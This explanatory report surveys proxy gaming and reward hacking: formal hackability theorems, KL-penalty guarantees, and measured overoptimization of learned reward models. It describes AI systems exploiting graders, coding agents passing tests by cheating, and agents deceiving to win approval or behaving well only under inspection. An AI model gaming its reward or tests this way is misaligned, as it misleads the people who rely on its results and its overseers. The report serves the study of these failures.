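# Proxy gaming since 2021: from learned reward models to coding agents

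## What the 2021 paper asked for

Proxy gaming means raising a measurable stand-in for a goal in ways that do not serve the goal or that harm it. A student who picks easy courses to protect a grade average is gaming a proxy, because this raises the average without improving the student's education. Machine learning is especially prone to proxy gaming because developers train a system to maximize a number that nearly always stands in for something they cannot measure directly. For example, ratings of answers stand in for helpfulness, and passed tests stand in for working software.

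In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues listed proxy gaming among the machine learning (ML) problems they considered urgent and ready for research. They sorted these problems into four areas: robustness (withstanding attacks and rare events), monitoring (spotting misuse and unexpected behavior), alignment (giving systems objectives that reflect human values) and systemic safety (addressing dangers in a system's surroundings, such as cyberattacks). Proxy gaming appears under alignment, in section 4.3, which is about how brittle proxies are. The remedies for proxy gaming come from the robustness and monitoring parts.

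Readers of the drafts disagreed about the choice of problems. The lead author, Dan Hendrycks, recalled in the Alignment Newsletter that well-informed readers often gave opposite advice, and that some thought parts of the alignment section were unimportant.

### The basic terms

The true objective is what a designer wants from a system, and the proxy is a measurable substitute for it. A policy is the rule a model or agent uses to choose its outputs or actions. In reinforcement learning, the policy improves by trial and error. The system produces an output, and a grader, which may be a game's scoreboard, a script or another model, returns a score called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely, without checking them against the true objective.

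When a goal is too vague to write down as a formula, developers often learn a proxy for it from people. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, a neural network that scores answers the way those people would. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model rates them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to get higher ratings. Lambert calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective".

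A survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, puts this in symbols. For a prompt x and an output y, r\*(x, y) is the true objective and r̃(x, y) the proxy reward. The proxy gap is the difference between them:

Δ(x, y) = r\*(x, y) − r̃(x, y)

A gap alone need not do damage. If the proxy scored every answer two points too low, the best answer would still come out on top. Trouble starts when the proxy gets the order wrong and places a worse answer above a better one, which Wang and colleagues call reward misspecification. A reward model is most likely to do this on outputs unlike the ones it learned from, so developers usually charge the policy for straying. During training it maximizes

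average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The second term is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained policy has moved from the model it started as. The number β sets how heavily that movement is penalized.

Optimization pressure is how strongly someone optimizes for a proxy, for example by running more training steps or choosing the best of more samples. Suppose one answer in a thousand is bad but gets a higher score from a reward model than every good answer. A user who takes the first answer will almost never get one of these bad answers. With the same reward model, someone who generates a thousand answers and keeps the top-scoring one will get a bad answer about 63 percent of the time, and with ten thousand answers a bad answer is nearly certain. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes this as amplification, where an error that is rare in the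 original model can become common once optimization has favored it.

Two other terms recur in this literature. Reward hacking is proxy gaming by a trained model, where the proxy is a training reward or a task score. Overoptimization is the stage when the proxy score keeps rising while the true objective falls. Later experiments measured this pattern in reward models.

The general principle is older than these systems. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in a 1975 article on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. Hendrycks and colleagues quoted the popular later wording of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), summarizing earlier research, describes the gap between a proxy and the goal as a property of the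 proxy that widens with optimization pressure, whatever the optimizer intends. Goodhart's law is an adage rather than a theorem, and *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* acknowledges that a single score can rank the outputs of a particular task perfectly, leaving nothing to exploit.

### The examples

Section 4.3 opens with the story of a governor of Delhi who offered a bounty for dead cobras, which led citizens to breed cobras, kill them and collect the money. The paper rightly adds "as the story goes", because the evidence for it is very thin. The Friends of Snakes Society, an Indian conservation group, searched newspapers and government files for *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson* and found no contemporary record of a breeding operation or a prosecution. It did find a bounty in Madras, where the government paid for more than 1.25 million dead snakes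 in a year and then, in May 1873, halved the rate and restricted it to cobras. A newspaper that September mentioned an allegation of breeding but doubted it because wild snakes were so plentiful. Officials in Bombay later cited the risk of breeding as a reason not to raise rewards, but naturalists they consulted in 1887 called the practice "highly improbable". Le Breton (2024), in *The Cobra Effect and the Colonial Gaze*, also found little evidence for the Delhi version.

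The next examples are students who take easier courses to raise their averages and academics who chase publication metrics at the expense of research impact. Both are familiar in universities, but Hendrycks and colleagues offered no data on either.

The boat race is the properly documented example, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Researchers trained a reinforcement learning agent on CoastRunners, a racing game. Most people think the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. The researchers had put the game into an internal benchmark because they assumed the score would reflect the informal goal. The trained agent steered into an isolated lagoon and turned in a large circle, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire,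 hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet it scored on average about 20 percent more than human players.

OpenAI suggested several fixes, including human feedback, a very small amount of which might have kept the boat out of the lagoon. That is plausible, but human feedback replaces a proxy that a programmer wrote with one that a model learns. OpenAI warned in the same post that if a neural network helps to supply the reward, its errors could create regions of high reward that correspond to no sensible goal. The 2021 recommendations start from that concern.

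In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues listed reward hacking among five practical research problems. Two of them, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, later co-wrote the 2021 paper. The 2016 paper's running example was an office-cleaning robot, which can close its eyes if it is rewarded for seeing no messes, or make messes to clean if it is rewarded for cleaning up. Amodei and colleagues traced such behavior to six general causes, including imperfect sensors, software complexity, errors in learned rewards and Goodhart's law. As an example of Goodhart's law, a robot's use of bleach may track how much it cleans, but if the reward is based on bleach use, the robot may pour bleach down the drain. They suggested several remedies, including a reward function that actively looks for cases the system rates highly and a human does not, and "trip wires", which are loopholes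 that engineers plant and monitor. They called these ideas preliminary, thought a full solution would be very difficult, and expected reward hacking to become more common as agents and environments grew more complex.

### The prescriptions

In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues added a more specific diagnosis. They described one neural network that defines a learned utility function and a second that tries to maximize it. The second network can score higher by finding and exploiting errors in the first. Researchers already knew a version of this problem from image recognition, where an attacker can search for small changes to a picture that make a classifier confidently wrong. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. Training a policy involves a similar search without an attacker, because outputs that the reward model overrates earn more reward and so become more common. In a later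 talk, *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, Hendrycks called a policy "functionally adversarial" to the proxy it optimizes. Because training can exploit a reward model's errors, the 2021 paper's first prescription was that learned reward functions should be adversarially robust, meaning that they should hold up against a search for their errors.

The proxy would not have to be perfect for this to work. In a follow-up essay on the 2021 list, Hendrycks argued that if gaming becomes hard enough, the optimizer may be driven to pursue the objective correctly. That depends on whether finding a flaw in the grader is harder than doing the task. A more capable policy gets better at both, so gaming could later become the easier option even if it is harder today.

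The proposal also had a practical weakness. It called for reward models of human values that could withstand adversarial attacks, but adversarial robustness was itself an unsolved problem on the same list, and the 2021 paper acknowledged that defenses were struggling to keep pace with attacks. The follow-up essay added that no model had human-level robustness even on MNIST, a very simple collection of handwritten digits, and that training image classifiers against attacks sharply reduced their accuracy on unaltered images.

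The second recommendation, to test reward functions regularly for exploitable loopholes, takes up half a sentence. Hendrycks and colleagues did not say who should run the tests or how often. They probably came closest to describing a procedure when discussing a different problem, hidden backdoors in models, for which they proposed a contest where researchers play both attacker and auditor.

Both of these prescriptions concern learned proxies, although the boat's score was ordinary game code. This now looks like an omission. Rewards that a program computes, such as the result of a test suite or an answer checker, are called verifiable rewards. Wang and colleagues count them as proxies too, since they depend only on the final result and not on how the model reached it. A test suite also covers only some of what a program is supposed to do. Coding agents have since exploited tests much as the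 boat exploited its targets, so a fair reading of the 2021 call includes graders of every kind.

The other half of the plan was monitoring, where the paper concentrated on human approval, a proxy that a model can raise by being right or by seeming right. The paper warned that advanced agents might become deceptive, "not out of malice" but because deception helps to maximize approval. It cited earlier systems that behaved well only under inspection. Volkswagen built cars to get past emissions monitors, and digital organisms evolved to play dead when watched. The proposed defenses included anomaly detectors, which flag unusual behavior and help operators decide when to stop an agent, and tools to verify statements that people could not check in a reasonable time. The paper also called for research on making models honest, so that they assert only what they believe.

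Hendrycks recorded two objections to relying on detection. It protects against a failure without removing the cause, and a warning is useless if it comes after a system can no longer be stopped. The answer in the same essay was that preventive measures will sometimes fail, so any serious safety effort needs a way to notice when they do. This seems right, but it means detection must come early enough to stop the system.

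Hendrycks and colleagues also discussed recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts or videos a user sees. In section 4.1 they observed that clicks and watch time are easy to measure but often leave out wellbeing or work against it, and they suggested research on aligning recommenders with wellbeing instead of engagement. In section 4.4 they wrote that some platforms had maximized clickthrough rates as an approximation of enjoyment, and had unintentionally addicted many users and lowered their wellbeing. They gave no figures. They classed this as an unintended consequence because neither the platform nor its optimizer had aimed at the result. It also fits the definition of proxy gaming at the start of this section, because the click count rose by means that did not serve the user.

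### Four questions

The paper set no metric for success and did not define what would count as progress. The closest thing to a forecast is in an appendix, where the authors rated each problem from one to three dots for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Proxy gaming received three for importance and two for each of the others. Two dots for tractability meant that they expected reliable and continual progress.

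This report restates the 2021 paper's prescriptions as four questions that evidence can settle. The paper contains no tests, so the tests attached to the questions are this report's own.

1. Do learned objectives resist optimization? A yes would mean that the true objective keeps improving, or at least does not fall, as training pushes the proxy up.
2. Is loophole testing routine? Developers would have to attack their own graders as a normal part of training and evaluation. Occasional discoveries by outsiders do not count.
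3. Do monitors catch gaming? For anomaly detectors Hendrycks and colleagues wanted few misses and few false alarms, because operators stop heeding an alarm that sounds too often. A monitor that recognizes only the tricks its builders have already seen would fall short.
4. Have platforms replaced engagement as a target? That requires a change in what the ranking system maximizes. A mission statement about wellbeing is not enough, and neither is a user survey that carries little weight in the ranking.

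## When a proxy reward cannot be gamed: the formal results

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted reward functions that hold up against a search for their errors, but did not define this property. A year later, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) called a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. They proved that almost no useful proxy meets this standard when policies can choose actions at random. Most of the guarantees in later papers come from limiting how far a system optimizes.

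### The definition

A reward function assigns each policy a single number, the total reward it can expect to collect. Write J₁(π) for the true value of a policy π and J₂(π) for its proxy value. The two reward functions are hackable over a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy and a true reward are unhackable as a pair if the proxy never scores a policy strictly above one with higher true reward. The proxy may still give equal scores to policies whose true rewards differ.

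Skalse and colleagues gave the example of a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If each clean room is worth 1 to the owner, a proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. One that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are instead worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives one point per room is unhackable. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together (worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone. The proxy is identical in the last two cases, so nobody could tell whether it is hackable by inspecting it alone.

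Two kinds of reward pair are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. If one reward is constant, which Skalse and colleagues call trivial, it ranks no policy above another. If the two rewards are equivalent, they put all policies in the same order, so the proxy is as good as the original. A designer would like a proxy between these extremes, simpler than the true objective but still safe to maximize.

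### Why random choice rules out nearly every proxy

Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), an unhackable pair of rewards must be equivalent unless one of them is trivial. They assumed a Markov decision process with finite numbers of states and actions. In this standard model, an agent moves between states by taking actions and collects a reward that depends on the current state and action.

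The reason is that expected reward is linear in how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there:

J(π) = sum over all s and a of R(s, a) × F(s, a)

Here R(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, and F(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy takes that action there, with later visits counting for less. Each policy is a point in a space of visit counts, and each reward function is a direction in which value rises at a constant rate. If the true and proxy directions differ in any way that a policy can affect, some small step raises value under one reward and lowers it under the other. Stochastic policies make that step possible because they can shift a little probability from any action to any other.

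For example, suppose three actions have true values of 0, 1 and 2 and proxy values of 0, 1 and 1.5. The proxy ranks the actions correctly. But a policy that plays the best action 60 percent of the time and the worst 40 percent has a true value of 1.2 and a proxy value of 0.9, while the middle action scores 1 on both. Switching from this policy to the middle action raises the proxy value and lowers the true value, so the pair is hackable.

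The same happens whenever the best action's share of such a mixture is between one half and two thirds. The mixture's true value exceeds the middle action's when that share is above one half, but its proxy value does so only above two thirds. The true and proxy rankings would agree if the middle action's proxy value were 0.75, halfway between the other two, as its true value is. The proxy has to match the relative sizes of the gaps between actions as well as their order, because the value of a random policy depends on both.

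In *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, Skalse and colleagues showed that the theorem still holds if one considers only policies that score close to the best possible, or only those that are nearly deterministic. A co-author's summary of the paper adds policies sufficiently close to a given base policy. This case matters for language models because the KL penalty is meant to keep a trained model near its starting point. Staying close may limit the damage, but it does not make the proxy unhackable.

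*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the theorem with a more general argument that does not need linearity. At any policy, one direction of change raises the true value fastest, and one raises the proxy value fastest. Unless these directions coincide, some adjustment to the policy improves one value and worsens the other. If they coincide everywhere, the two rewards order all policies identically. The same argument covers agents that plan inside a learned simulation, or world model. Even with a perfect reward function, an imperfect simulation will rank some policies in the wrong order unless it is equivalent to reality or makes no distinctions between policies.

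### The exception for finite sets

Skalse and colleagues also showed that if an agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, every reward function has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. In the three-action example, if the agent must pick one action outright, a proxy with values 0, 1 and 1 is unhackable because it ties the top two actions without reversing the order of any pair.

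The general proof starts with the true reward and gradually changes it toward one that reverses the order of some pair of policies. A pair must tie before it reverses, and the reward at that tie is the proxy the proof needs. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects a small gap in the theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. This condition is needed because, with only two policies, any proxy that ranks one above the other either agrees with the true order and is equivalent to the true reward, or reverses the order and is hackable.

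In the summary, the co-author considers the finite result unlikely to help in practice, because the proxy it produces is just the true reward slightly adjusted. A designer would already need to know the true reward to construct it.

### Whether the theorem covers language models

Language models fit the setting fairly well. A finite vocabulary and a maximum length allow only finitely many texts, though the number is very large. The model normally samples each token (a word or piece of a word) from a probability distribution, which makes it a stochastic policy.

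Two assumptions are less secure. The first is that the set of policies allows small adjustments in every direction, so that the probability of any action in any state can change independently. A network with a fixed number of weights cannot independently adjust its behavior after every possible text, so strictly speaking its policies do not satisfy this condition. Among infinite policy sets that do not satisfy it, Skalse and colleagues found some with useful unhackable proxies and some without. The second assumption is that the true objective is a reward function. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) notes that recent research disputes whether maximizing a reward can fully describe human preferences.

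Neither gap is very reassuring. A capable network can usually do slightly better on some prompts at the expense of others, and the pair is hackable if the proxy ranks even one such trade wrongly. It is therefore reasonable to assume that any reward model in use is hackable.

### A bad policy may exist without training finding it

A hackable proxy does not necessarily cause training to lower the true value. In the three-action example, the proxy is hackable, but the action with the highest proxy value is also the best one. If training starts from the 60–40 mixture and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, it mostly shifts probability from the worst action to the best. The true value rises all the way to 2, and training never makes the harmful switch to the middle action, even though that switch is possible.

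Skalse and colleagues made no assumption about the path optimization takes, and wrote that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. They also thought their definition might be too strict, partly because it treats the two rewards symmetrically. A pair of rewards counts as hackable if some policy has a very high true value and a low proxy value, even if training would never find that policy. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They suggested ignoring reversals below some size, or weighting them by how likely training is to encounter them.

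*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies the first suggestion to learned simulations and proves a guarantee. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest error in the simulation's predicted probabilities for the next state. If the planning horizon is shorter than √(ε/δ) steps, no reversal can exceed ε in both reality and the simulation. This bound on reversals grows with the square of the horizon, so planning 100 steps ahead instead of 10 permits reversals 100 times as large.

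### When full optimization does harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, identified conditions under which training is certain to reach a bad outcome if it continues long enough. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, the proxy includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs between attributes. If a system maximizes the proxy and settles at a fixed point, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum.

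Their example is a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. Total utility is the sum of these four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. An even split gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality, the system eventually puts all its resources into those two. Each reaches about 7.1, the other two fall to zero, and the total is about 14.1. A system that began with nearly everything in diversity and wellbeing would first raise total utility by moving some resources toward revenue, and would then lower it.

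In the general theorem, the loss has no limit if two conditions hold. Any change to the world, taken far enough, must become either impossible or undesirable, as happens when each attribute brings diminishing returns. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall low enough to matter. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed two remedies. The system can hold the omitted attributes constant, or people can keep replacing the proxy with one that covers whatever currently matters most. The second remedy works only if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to respond. In their model, combining the two leads to the best possible state.

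The theorem only partly fits language models. A reward model reads the whole answer, so it does not literally leave anything out, but it may barely respond to qualities that its raters could not check, such as the accuracy of an obscure claim. Length limits and readers' patience act as a budget. The assumption of unlimited optimization fails most clearly, since real training runs end. The theorem therefore describes where a run is heading, and a developer may stop while the proxy is still useful. Retraining the reward model on fresh outputs would be equivalent to replacing the proxy.

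Two later papers show that a small error in a proxy can be enough for an agent to game it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyzes a proxy that gives some credit for an intermediate step as well as for the final goal. In its main example, reaching the goal earns a very large reward M but sends the agent back to an ordinary state for a long time. The agent can average M/20 by staying at the intermediate step, which is more than it would average by finishing. The agent can only do this in a long task that lets it linger, so the result applies more naturally to agents that receive partial credit than to a chatbot giving one answer.

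*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) measures how many bits of information a proxy contains about the true reward. It proves that unless this number is astronomical, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes the expected proxy reward will cause a catastrophe. The paper also proves a more hopeful result, which it calls Goldilocks' Law. However few bits are available, some proxy leads to better outcomes than today's as long as the agent's capabilities are sufficiently constrained. This result assumes that some policies chosen without any information about the true reward are better than others. Neither theorem establishes whether a particular language model is already capable enough for the first to apply.

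### Stopping early

A developer who cannot perfect the proxy can still try to stop training before the true reward falls. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explained why the true reward often rises first. Plotted by their visit counts, the possible policies form a solid with flat faces and deterministic policies at its corners. Training moves the policy through this solid in the direction of the proxy reward. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's direction, both rewards rise at first. When the policy reaches a face, it turns and moves along the face in a direction that still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward. It turns again at each further face, and the proxy rises less per unit of distance after each turn.

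Their stopping rule uses this slowdown. It assumes the developer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, and it stops training once the proxy reward gained per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. Until then, no true reward within that angle can have fallen, but further training could lower at least one.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial environments, including grids and random decision problems with up to 512 states. Without the rule, optimizing the proxy harder eventually lowered the true reward in 19.3 percent of experiments. By the 2022 theorem, most of these reward pairs should have been hackable, so this low rate is direct evidence that a hackable proxy can often be optimized without lowering the true reward. The rule prevented every drop, but it also lost 10 to 44 percent of the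 reward on average, depending on the environment, because it is designed for the worst true reward within the angle, which is usually not the actual one.

For language models, the main obstacle is estimating θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggested using expert judgments or the amount of data behind a learned reward. If the estimate is too low, the guarantee is lost and the result can be as bad as training without the rule. There are also too many possible texts to compute visit counts exactly, though sampling can approximate them.

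A simpler approach is to measure the true objective on a small sample and stop optimizing when it starts to fall. That would be risky if the true reward could fall from one peak and later climb to a higher one. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the average true reward has at most one turning point as optimization pressure increases, so it has one peak, one trough, or neither. The theorem applies when a single setting controls the output distribution and raising it shifts the distribution toward higher values in a regular way. These conditions suit selection among finished answers better than a training run, which changes billions of weights and may not shift the outputs so regularly.

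### What a KL penalty can guarantee

Training on human feedback usually uses a KL penalty as a restraint. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that how well the penalty works depends on how often the proxy makes enormous errors. They wrote the proxy reward as the true value plus an error. An error is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve, as with many financial losses, and light-tailed if they become rare at least exponentially fast, as in a bell curve.

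With a heavy tail, a policy can obtain an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model. Suppose the starting model produces an answer with a reward above t with probability 1/t³. Rewards above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers. A policy that produces them 1 percent of the time raises its average reward by about 10 or more, at a KL divergence of only about 0.15. A policy that produces rewards above a million just once in 100,000 answers achieves a similar gain at a divergence of about 0.0003. With an exponential tail, where the probability is e⁻ᵗ, the divergence is about 10 in both cases.

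Such a policy almost always behaves normally, so its average true value is about the same as the starting model's. Kwa and colleagues called this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes earlier work that compares the error's tail with the goal's. When the goal has the heavier tail, optimization remains useful. As the error's tail grows heavier relative to the goal's, further optimization becomes useless and then harmful.

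The positive result in *Catastrophic Goodhart* needs stronger assumptions. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the true value without bound. The independence assumption is the most questionable. Suppose a reward model is right on average at every level of quality, but its scores are noisy for middling answers and exact for very good and very bad ones. The highest scores will then go almost entirely to middling answers with large positive errors, and selecting more strongly for high scores will not produce excellent answers.

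A language model with a limited input length cannot strictly have a heavy-tailed reward, because there are finitely many texts and the reward has a maximum. Kwa and colleagues therefore tested whether rewards look heavy-tailed over the range that matters. They scored tens of thousands of random or model-written texts with two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and the scores were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for texts that the larger model would overrate. A policy that used the best one 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 in reward, which is very little for that much divergence. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and both models are small by current standards.

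Experiments have found overoptimization in reward models despite light-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues thought the most likely explanation was that errors depend on true quality. Verifiable rewards have the same weakness. A test that gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure has no tail, but a program that cheats to pass has a large error because its true value is low.

The negative result from Kwa and colleagues also shows only that policies exploiting a heavy tail exist. Many other kinds of policy score well, and the researchers thought training would more likely increase both the reward and the KL divergence, which leaves room for real improvement. They did establish that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on human feedback has worked as well as it has.

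### Proxies that correlate with the goal

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, replaced the strict definition of hackability with one closer to how designers choose proxies. They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that this policy visits. Such a proxy is hackable if maximizing it can yield less true reward than the base policy earns. In their traffic simulation, average speed is a good proxy for short travel times under normal driving. A policy that maximizes it blocks the on-ramps so that cars already on the highway can go faster, leaving drivers on the ramps to wait indefinitely.

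This definition ignores proxies that have nothing to do with the goal and small reversals among good policies. It also allows a useful guarantee. If r is the correlation under the base policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Each gain is the improvement over the base policy, in standard deviations of that reward. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy's distribution of states and actions has moved from the base policy's. It grows much faster than KL divergence when the new policy does things the base policy almost never did.

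Suppose the correlation is 0.8, proxy scores follow a bell curve, and a developer keeps the best-scoring of several answers. The formula guarantees a true gain of about 0.44 standard deviations with four answers, about 0.19 with 16, and no gain with 25. Choosing from 25 answers is not necessarily harmful, because the guarantee has to hold for every proxy with that correlation, including ones that fail badly on rare answers. If the true and proxy scores jointly followed a bell curve, the true value would keep rising as the developer generated more answers.

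The assumptions are easier to meet than those of the other guarantees. The new policy may only do things that the base policy had some chance of doing, a condition that holds for a language model that samples from its full vocabulary. Developers can estimate the correlation by having careful judges score a sample of the base model's outputs. The formula gives a lower bound but does not guarantee improvement, and Laidlaw and colleagues showed that such a guarantee is difficult to obtain in general. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) repairs the proxy instead and proves that the result is not hackable in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense.

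An agent that acts over many steps needs a different penalty for departing from the base policy than a chatbot that gives a single answer. For a single answer, comparing action probabilities is equivalent to comparing how often each policy visits each state. Over many steps, small changes in each action can lead to states the base policy never reached. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step to save money ended with glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that in such settings, almost no penalty based only on action probabilities can guarantee a minimum true reward. This limit affects language models that use tools or hold long conversations.

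In experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues, penalties on visits worked better than penalties on actions in all four environments where the two differ. In the diabetes simulation, the usual KL penalty on actions did no better than the base policy, while the chi-squared penalty on visits cut the loss by about a third. For a language model answering single prompts, the base policy scored 16.37, training without a penalty scored 9.16, training with a KL penalty scored 16.81, and training with a chi-squared penalty scored 16.94. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the variation between KL runs. The "true" reward in the language-model test was itself a larger reward model, and the researchers found that it could also be hacked with enough optimization pressure.

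## How learned reward models fail as optimization increases

The theorems don't establish how soon or how badly a real reward model fails. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Optimizing a learned reward first improved the answers and then made them worse, along curves regular enough to predict.

### The training pipeline

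*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve a model that already imitated human-written summaries of Reddit posts. Labelers read a post with two summaries and picked the better summary. The team released 64,832 of these comparisons.

Their reward model, a language model altered to output a single number, learned from the comparisons by turning its scores into predictions about the labelers:

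P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If summary A scores one point more than summary B, the predicted chance that a labeler prefers A is 73 percent. A two-point lead raises it to 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so the zero point is arbitrary.

During reinforcement learning, Stiennon and colleagues applied the KL penalty one summary at a time, by subtracting a term from each score:

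r(x, y) − β × log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy writes summary y for post x, and π₀(y|x) is the starting model's probability. If training has made a summary 100 times as likely, the penalty is about 4.6β. Averaged over the policy's own summaries, the penalty equals β times the KL divergence from the starting model. It limits drift and keeps the policy's output varied. Developers can also collect comparisons of the new policy's outputs and retrain the reward model, as in the online version of *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019).

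Labelers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with the method to the human-written ones 61 percent of the time. They preferred summaries from a model ten times larger, trained only by imitation, 43 percent of the time.

### A model in place of the labelers

To find where improvement stops, researchers need to know the true quality of answers at many levels of optimization, and human judgments are too expensive for that. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the human labelers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project, and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for testing.

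They then optimized a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked the gold score. One method was reinforcement learning, mostly with the KL penalty switched off. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks one. Best-of-n involves no training, and its KL divergence depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives about 1.4 for ten answers and 5.9 for a thousand.

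One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Among ten answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Among 30 answers, the top scorer was a muddled remark about stirring liquids, and among 100 it was a description of a tornado. The proxy score of the chosen answer rose from 0.23 to 0.65 to 0.90, while its gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.15 to −0.34. Results for single prompts are noisy, but the averages over many prompts followed smooth curves.

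### The two curves and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and let R be the gain in gold reward over the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The number α describes the early benefit of optimizing, and β describes how quickly that benefit shrinks. This β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty.

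For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gain peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β). It falls back to zero at d = α/β, twice as far.

If α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 and takes about 1,400 samples. The curve is very flat around the peak. Sixteen samples already give a gain of 0.99, and 60,000 still give 1.16. The gain falls back to zero at d = 5, but getting there would take about 200 billion samples. With these numbers, a developer using best-of-n would waste computing power long before doing much harm.

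For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gain is α − β log d − β. The gain peaks at βd when d = e^(α/β − 1), and falls to zero at e times that distance (about 2.7 times). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the gain peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7 and falls to zero when d is 7.4. The formula cannot be right very close to the starting policy, because its slope there is infinite.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after looking at results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

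Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to make it worse. Best-of-n stays near the starting policy because its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step builds on the last, and without a penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. A given KL divergence therefore represents different amounts of optimization in the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL divergence, the methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

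Random error in the proxy cannot by itself explain the decline. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, with both following bell curves of equal width, the gold score would rise by half as much as the proxy score and would never fall. Heavy-tailed errors, discussed in the previous section, would break this pattern. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout that data, the reward model learns to favor length, and the policy then writes answers far longer than anyone wants.

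### What moved the peak

Larger reward models were more robust to optimization. In the reinforcement learning runs, one value of α fit every proxy size, while β shrank steadily as the proxy grew, so the gold score peaked later and at a higher value. The trends were smooth enough to predict the peak gold score for a proxy of a given size.

More data also helped, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference, but training on 8,000 different comparisons helped substantially.

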